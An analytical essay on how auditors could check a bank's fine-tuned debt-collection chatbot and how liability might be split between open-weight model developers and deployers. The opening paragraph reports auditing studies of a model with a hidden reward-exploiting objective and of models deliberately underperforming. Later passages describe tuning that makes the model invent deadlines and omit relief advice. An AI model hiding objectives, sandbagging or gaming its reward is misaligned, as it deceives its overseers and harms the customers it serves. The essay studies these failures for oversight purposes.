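Training records appear to help auditors a great deal. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams looked for the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it is unclear how much each helped. Kocher and colleagues also describe a later exercise in which auditors had to find out which models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one of five correctly.

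Nobody can yet say which comparison method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that two leading methods have been tested on different kinds of model and scored differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether a feature found inside a tuned model came from the tuning or was already there. For the bank, counting mentions of relief in both models' replies is cruder than any of these methods but probably more reliable.

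### Inspecting without taking data away

The simplest way to protect customers' messages is to audit them at the bank. The auditor works on the bank's machines, runs her own tests and leaves with notes that both sides have checked for personal data. Supervisors already examine loan files this way. It requires little beyond her time, but she has to trust that the files on the screen are the ones the engineers used.

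A secure enclave lets the auditor see even less of the data. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory and signs a statement identifying the program. The bank and the auditor agree on the tests, the bank loads the comparisons and models, and only the results come out. Recent data-centre chips can run enclaves at close to normal speed, so they could handle the bank's 70-billion-parameter model. The main weakness is that the bank owns the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by tapping the computer's memory with equipment costing under $1,000. The enclave would be safer in a data centre that neither party controls.

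Published results can also leak information, for instance if a table shows that one small team always chose relief. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one person's records, and for any set of possible results, it requires

probability of the results under A ≤ e^ε × probability of the results under B

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with an average size equal to the largest change one person could cause, divided by ε. Suppose 200 employees made 500 choices each. At an ε of 1, the noise needed to hide any one employee's choices would shift a count by about 500 on average, or 0.5% of all 100,000 choices. For a branch with five employees and 2,500 choices, the same noise would be 20%. Differential privacy therefore suits figures for the whole bank but not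 for small groups.

Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor rely on mathematics instead of trusting the machine. In a zero-knowledge proof, the bank convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a tuned model came from a particular public base model, a declared training procedure and a dataset that the trainer had committed to. The method is designed mainly for adapters. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a method for datasets that an authority has approved, which attaches a proof to each of the model's replies.

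Proving every step of training is still far too slow for a bank. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the running times of earlier systems. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps would take over ten days, and the bank's model is about 7,000 times larger. Another system, which proves that training was differentially private, took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters.

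Liang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving only how the finished model performs. The trainer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. A proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. The times are sums of separately measured operations and omit some of the computation. Committing to the weights adds about two minutes per billion parameters, once per model.

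The auditor could use this method to compare how readily the bank's model writes relief-rights and pay-now replies. Testing both kinds of reply to 200 messages would take about 15 hours on a 13-billion-parameter model. She would learn nothing about which comparisons the bank had trained on.

### A protocol for the bank

The bank could combine the cheaper methods into an audit that takes weeks rather than months.

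Before training, the bank freezes the comparisons, the judging instructions, the planned settings and any pairs that the engineers intend to discard. It then computes a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The bank gives the hash to the auditor and keeps the files. Each record should include a random value so that nobody can work out its contents by hashing guesses.

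The auditor then tests whether replies that mention relief lose more often than chance. She picks the sample herself, from pairs in which the customer reports hardship and only one reply mentions relief. If relief made no difference, these replies would lose about half the time. She also checks for differences in length, which might explain part of the result. The number of pairs she needs is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

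where p₀ is 50 percent and p₁ is the rate of losing that she wants to be able to detect. The constants give her a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

After tuning, the bank hashes the new weights too. The auditor reveals her test messages only after that, and sends them to the base model and the tuned model with the same settings. A standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of messages needed.

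| What the auditor wants to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Relief replies lose 75% of comparisons | 29 pairs |
| They lose 60% | 194 pairs |
| They lose 55% | 782 pairs |
| Mentions of relief fall from 80% to 57% of replies | 63 messages |
| They fall from 80% to 75% | 1,093 messages |
| Invented deadlines rise from 2% to 5% of replies | 588 messages |

The effects in the bank's example are large enough to show up in an afternoon's work. The smaller ones need more care, partly because choices by the same employee tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05 and the auditor takes six choices from each of 200 employees, her 1,200 pairs are worth

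1,200 / (1 + 5 × 0.05) = 960

independent ones. That is still enough to detect a rate of 55 percent.

The final report contains no customer text. Its findings might be that replies mentioning relief lost 75 percent of comparisons, give or take 3 points, that adding a sentence about relief lowered the reward by 1.1, and that tuning reduced the share of replies mentioning relief from 80 to 57 percent. The report would also include the test code, the sampling rule and the hashes, so that another auditor could repeat the work at the bank.

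For the loan tool, the auditor would instead send matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent origin or sex and compare the recommendations.

### How the audit could fail

The bank could commit to one dataset and train on another. The hash proves that the files have not changed since a certain date, but not that the bank trained on them. Until proofs of training become practical, the best check is to retrain the reward model from the committed files while the auditor watches. By the earlier estimate, this takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for one modern chip, that is about 58 hours, or 7 hours on eight chips. The new reward model won't match the old one exactly, because training is partly random. But if the old one penalises relief heavily and the new one doesn't, the bank should have to explain the difference. To catch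 pairs that engineers deleted before the commitment, the auditor could ask staff how many comparisons they made and check that total against the committed files.

If the bank chooses the tests, it can choose easy ones. Customers who ask for their balance get much the same answer from both models, so a test full of such questions would show little change. The protocol prevents this by keeping the test messages secret until the bank has committed to its weights. A bank that pays for its own audit can still pick an undemanding auditor.

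The bank may also re-tune the model after the audit, and the results may not hold for the new version. The auditor could return without notice and compare the hash of the live weights with the one in her report, or send test messages to the chat as an ordinary customer. In disputed cases, proofs of inference could show that a particular model produced a particular reply, although they still require a lot of computation for large models.

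There is no agreed standard for acceptable values, and no technical method can supply one. An auditor can establish that the bank's model mentions relief in 57 percent of replies, but somebody else has to decide whether that is enough. If the law requires lenders to tell every customer in hardship about relief, even the base model fails, because it mentions relief in only 80 percent of replies. Where no such rule exists, the bank could argue that its staff mention relief less often on the phone, and a debt adviser could answer that the staff don't mention it often enough either.

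## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Legislators wrote most of the rules described so far without private re-tuning in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who is liable for failures that start in each layer of an AI system. Proposals for assigning this liability differ partly because their supporters start from different principles.

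### Principles and where they point

Different principles hold that responsibility should follow control over the model, knowledge of the risk, benefit from the model's use, or the ability to prevent harm at the lowest cost. They don't always assign responsibility to the same party, as two harms from the bank's model illustrate. In the first, the model leaves out advice about relief because collections staff preferred replies without it. The second comes from the hidden flaw described in the discussion of liability. The developer knew, but did not disclose, that the base model sometimes tells people who mention an illness that a court has already ruled against them.

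| Principle | Missing relief advice | False court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bank | Developer before release, bank afterwards |
| Knowledge | Bank | Developer |
| Benefit | Bank | Mostly the bank; the developer too if wide use earns it money |
| Prevention at least cost | Bank | Developer |

Slater bases responsibility on knowledge and control. He objects to rules that broadly require developers to monitor what others do with their work, but he does not ask for a general exemption for open models. One of his examples is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. It largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and has lighter rules for certain "stewards" of that software. Slater's test makes the bank responsible for the missing relief advice. It also holds the developer more responsible for the false court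 rulings than some open-source advocates might expect, because the developer knew about them and could have fixed or disclosed them before release.

The case for assigning responsibility according to who benefits is mainly moral. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, but add that the law has no tool to enforce this. Benefit is also hard to measure when the weights are free, since the developer may gain only a better reputation or some customers for its cloud service.

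The least-cost principle comes from the economic analysis of accident law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Shavell's 1987 work on it. Suppose the developer could find and fix the false court rulings for €50,000, while each of 200 lenders could do so for €5,000. Each lender would spend less than the developer, but together they would spend €1 million. The bank could fix the missing relief advice just by adding a line to its judging instructions. The same work warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

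### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so with few exceptions nobody can judge it from the model alone. They give the example of a phishing email, which may differ from an ordinary one only in the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

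The essay is mostly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking. It still fits the missing relief advice rather well, because whether a reply should mention relief depends on the customer's circumstances and on national law, neither of which the developer knows when it publishes the weights. The argument fits the false court rulings less well, because they would be wrong at any bank. Narayanan and Kapoor leave reliance on flawed legal advice outside their argument and accept that studying models makes sense in such cases.

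Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes many criticisms of model-centred governance as compelling, but reports the view that some harmful outputs are easiest to prevent during development. For the bank, the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the titles, since both sides could agree that the developer should fix false court rulings and the bank should decide what its model tells people in arrears.

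### The enterprise answers for everything after download

The simplest approach would make the bank responsible for everything its model does, including faults inherited from the original model. Customers would know whom to sue, and developers could publish weights without worrying about claims from the customers of a company they have never dealt with. The bank is also the only party that can switch the model off.

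Few people defend this position in full. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes fairly close, proposing that developers who join a private oversight scheme be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm that don't depend on a contract) when a user misuses their model. A weaker version would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Developers would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection law. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models. But she says only that developers should not have to manage risk alone, which does not support excusing them.

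A developer that bears no responsibility has little reason to look for flaws or disclose them. Supporters of exempting developers could reply that banks choose their base models and will avoid developers that publish no test results. Large banks may well do so, but even they would struggle to avoid a flaw that the developer had found and not disclosed. A small lender with no machine-learning engineers would find this even harder.

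### The original developer keeps duties for foreseeable re-tuning

Another proposal would have the developer keep some duties for the kinds of re-tuning it can foresee. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that companies can increase a model's risks unintentionally, and the danger may be greater when the weights are public. The developer can do little about these risks after release because, as Casper and colleagues emphasise, nobody can recall the copies.

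In a November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues largely take this approach. They want developers to assess the versions that others might make from a model and, before release, to tune trial copies for harmful purposes to find out what an attacker could get from the weights. Developers would withhold a model whose risks were unacceptable. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier of dangerous capabilities, so the bank's base model would probably fall outside it.

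Foreseeability sets no obvious limit on a developer's responsibility. Any developer can foresee that someone will use its model to collect debts, and a developer that had to answer for every foreseeable use might stop publishing weights. A narrower duty would require the developer only to test its model and report the results. By the earlier estimates, the bank's tuning used about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train its base model. A developer could run ten trial tunings of that size, on ordinary work such as customer service, for about 0.14 percent of the original computing, plus staff time. The trials might reveal that tuning weakens certain safeguards, though not that one bank's collections staff dislike mentioning relief. This duty seems reasonable for a company that can afford to train a large model.

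### Each party answers for its own contribution

It sounds fair for each party to answer only for what it added. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that Nevada and Oregon likewise generally make each defendant in a negligence case pay only its own share.

Tse and colleagues divide duties in a similar way but do not divide liability. They say that developers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and deployers each need their own governance, because a developer's internal controls do not cover the people who change or run the model after release. The bank adapts, hosts and deploys its own model, so it would run three of these four sets of checks itself. The framework also leaves open who is accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. It offers even less guidance on a case like the bank's, where the harm comes from ordinary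 business judgments.

The developer's and the bank's contributions can be impossible to separate. In the earlier example, the bank's tuning at a beta of 0.1 raised the share of replies with invented deadlines from 2 to 99.8 percent, so about 98 percent of those deadlines would disappear without the tuning. All of them would disappear if the base model had never invented deadlines, because in the idealised formula tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. Counted this way, the bank caused about 98 percent of the invented deadlines and the developer caused all of them, which adds up to more than 100 percent.

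Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint result like this, the Shapley value. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join:

developer's share = ½ × (2 + 99.8) = 50.9 points

bank's share = ½ × (97.8 + 0) = 48.9 points

The developer would bear 51 percent of the blame and the bank 49 percent. Most people would probably reject that split, because the bank chose the settings that turned a rare fault into a near certainty.

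Courts don't need such a formula because they regularly divide blame by judging how badly each party behaved, and a judge could reasonably assign most of it to the bank. The more serious problem is that the victim receives less compensation if one party is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Jurors may also shift blame away from the AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, blame shifted to the victim alone in 23 records (24 percent).

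### Both are fully liable to the victim

Under joint and several liability, a victim could collect her whole loss from either responsible party and leave them to divide it, as under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* recommends this rule for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. It notes that Nevada and Oregon already apply the rule, as an exception, to certain environmental harms, but acknowledges that the rule would not help a victim whom jurors hold solely to blame.

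A developer that earned nothing from the bank could have to pay for a loss that was mostly the bank's fault. If that happened often, universities and small laboratories might stop publishing weights. Supporters can answer that the rule applies only to liable parties, so a developer whose model had no relevant defect would owe nothing. A legislature could also exempt non-commercial releases, as the Directive does. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* accepts that deployment might slow, but argues that stronger incentives to align models and insure against harm would be worth it. This argument is convincing for a large company that concealed a flaw, but less so for a small laboratory that honestly missed one.

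### Economic models of a developer and a specialist

There is little evidence on whether developers would do less if only enterprises had duties, so several researchers have studied the question with game theory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between two companies, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it. First, a regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share revenue. Next, the developer brings the model to a certain level of safety, and the specialist raises it to a final level. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

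In the simplest version, with the cost and revenue constants set to one, the payoffs are

developer's payoff = δ × s − g²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × s − (s − g)²

where δ (delta) is the developer's share of revenue. A safer product earns more, but each further improvement costs more than the last. With an even split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point another unit of safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product ends up at 0.5.

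Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway and can still make a small profit. The table gives the outcomes of this and other rules with an even split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
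|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist: 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer: 0.5; specialist: 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an even split, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule backfires in this way. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, but it may leave the specialist with no profit.

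They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. The companies do not achieve this on their own because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the work on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers. He adds that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

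The model fits the bank's case poorly in three ways. First, a developer that gives its weights away gets no share of the bank's revenue, so δ is zero. In the formula, such a developer invests nothing even without regulation, so regulation cannot make it invest less. Real developers of open-weight models do invest in safety, for reasons the formula leaves out. Second, the model assumes that the specialist can only add safety, but in the experiments described earlier, tuning often reduced it. Third, the model assumes that safer products earn more, but the bank may collect more money from customers who don't know about relief.

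*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that use the same provider's AI. The provider invests in safety and then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. When the provider does more safety work, the firms do less, but never by enough to lower overall safety. Laufer and colleagues found that overall safety could fall, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees do not reflect the full value of a safer model to the firms.

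In Tsoy's model, firms care about safety because accidents damage their reputation or lead to fines. If a customer never learns that she could have asked for relief, the bank faces neither consequence, so it has little commercial reason to fix the problem. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results in this model. This may not hold for a developer that charges no fee and so cannot pass the cost on, and Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future work.

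Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study rules that reward openness, as the AI Act does when it excuses open-source developers from some documentation. The developer and the specialist first bargain over revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make a model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve its performance. Leaving out hosting costs, the payoffs are

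developer's payoff = [ε × openness + δ × (1 − openness)] × final performance − release costs − penalty

specialist's payoff = [1 − δ × (1 − openness)] × final performance − (improvement)² / openness

Here ε is the value of a good reputation. The developer pays the penalty only if its model is less open than the law's definition of open source requires. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but reduces the developer's licensing revenue. If the definition is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays, and nobody gains. When the base model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies because the specialist makes improvements it would not otherwise make, but when the base model is strong, the rule moves money from the developer to the specialist.

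Qiu and colleagues generally treat openness and performance as good, but acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Nobody in their model suffers harm, so it can't be used to decide who should compensate the bank's customers. It does suggest a drawback to making developers liable for what others do with their weights. Liability would make release more expensive, and the developer of a strong model already has a good commercial reason to keep it closed.

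### What the bank could do internally

Whatever the law says about liability, the bank needs a way to notice what it is teaching its model. It could start by having a senior officer approve the judging instructions before staff compare any replies. This would take a few hours of the officer's time, and an officer who has to sign a one-page document might at least ask whether a "useful" reply should mention relief. The officer should also approve the tuning settings and the test results, because approving the instructions is not enough if an engineer can later set beta to 0.1.

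The bank could also publish a statement of the values it intends the model to have. The statement should make specific promises, such as "The assistant tells every customer who reports hardship how to ask for a payment pause." A debt adviser could check that in an afternoon, whereas "We treat customers fairly" is too vague to be useful. A specific statement would be easy to write, but a customer could use it against the bank if the bank broke its promise, so the bank's lawyers would prefer the vague version. A regulator would therefore probably have to specify which subjects the statement must cover.

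A log of tuning runs would be cheaper still, since software can write most of it. For each run, including those the engineers discarded, the log should record the base model, the data, beta, the length of training and who approved it. The bank might resist because the log would help a claimant prove what the bank did. If logging is voluntary, companies with a lot to hide are less likely to keep a good log.

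Retesting costs more. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model whenever its training data, post-training methods or certain other features change materially. The bank should retest after every run, because Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments showed that repeating the same training can give a different result. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) argues that audits should cover whole systems, because problems can compound as components interact. The bank would therefore need to test the chat that customers use, with its instructions and filters, as well as the model. Reading 2,000 test replies at one a minute would take about 33 hours per run, or 133 hours a year if the bank re-tuned every quarter. That is a modest expense for a bank, but a small charity might struggle to afford it.

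A channel for reporting flaws to the original developer would mostly benefit people other than whoever reports the flaw. If the bank discovered the false court rulings, the developer could confirm them, warn other users and update the model's safety card if it had one. The bank would have to reproduce the fault with invented customers to protect the real ones, and it might worry that a report would look like an admission of using a faulty model. Legal protection for reports made in good faith would ease that worry. The developer would have to pay staff to read and investigate reports. If it gives its weights away, it can't cover this by raising their price, so the money would have to come from its other business or its donors.

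### The bank under each allocation

Suppose a customer loses €10,000 in each of the two cases and the law compensates this kind of loss. In the case involving false court rulings, suppose a court assigns 80 percent of the blame to the developer for concealing the flaw and 20 percent to the bank for not testing. For the developer-duty row, suppose the developer alone answers for a flaw it concealed.

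| Allocation | Missing relief advice | False court rulings: who finally pays | False court rulings: what the customer gets if she can't reach the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise answers for everything | Bank pays €10,000 | Bank pays €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Developer keeps duties for foreseeable re-tuning | Bank pays €10,000 | Developer pays €10,000 | Nothing |
| Each answers for its own contribution | Bank pays €10,000 | Developer pays €8,000, bank €2,000 | €2,000 |
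| Both are fully liable | Bank pays €10,000; the developer is not liable | Developer pays €8,000, bank €2,000 | €10,000 |

The bank would be responsible for the missing relief advice under any of these allocations, because it wrote the instructions, employed the judges and set beta, while the developer did nothing wrong. The developer would share the cost only if the law expected it to foresee and guard against training by collections staff, which would be a demanding standard. The customer may never find out she has a claim, so the bank's log and test results would help her more than a different liability rule.

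For the false court rulings, full liability for both companies seems the best of the four proposals. The customer gets her €10,000 either way, and the developer still has a reason to disclose what it knows. If the developer can't be made to pay, the bank has to cover the developer's €8,000 share, which is hard on a company that was only a fifth at fault. But the bank chose the base model and could have tested it or insured against the loss, while the customer had no say in which model answered her.

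The rule works best if developers must also publish the flaws they find. With that information, the bank could have avoided the loss by choosing another model or by blocking any reply that mentioned a court ruling. The argument is weaker for a small debt-advice charity, which a few claims of this size could close. A legislature could cap what such an organisation owes for flaws it did not create, but the injured customer would then bear the rest of the loss unless a public fund or an insurer covered it.
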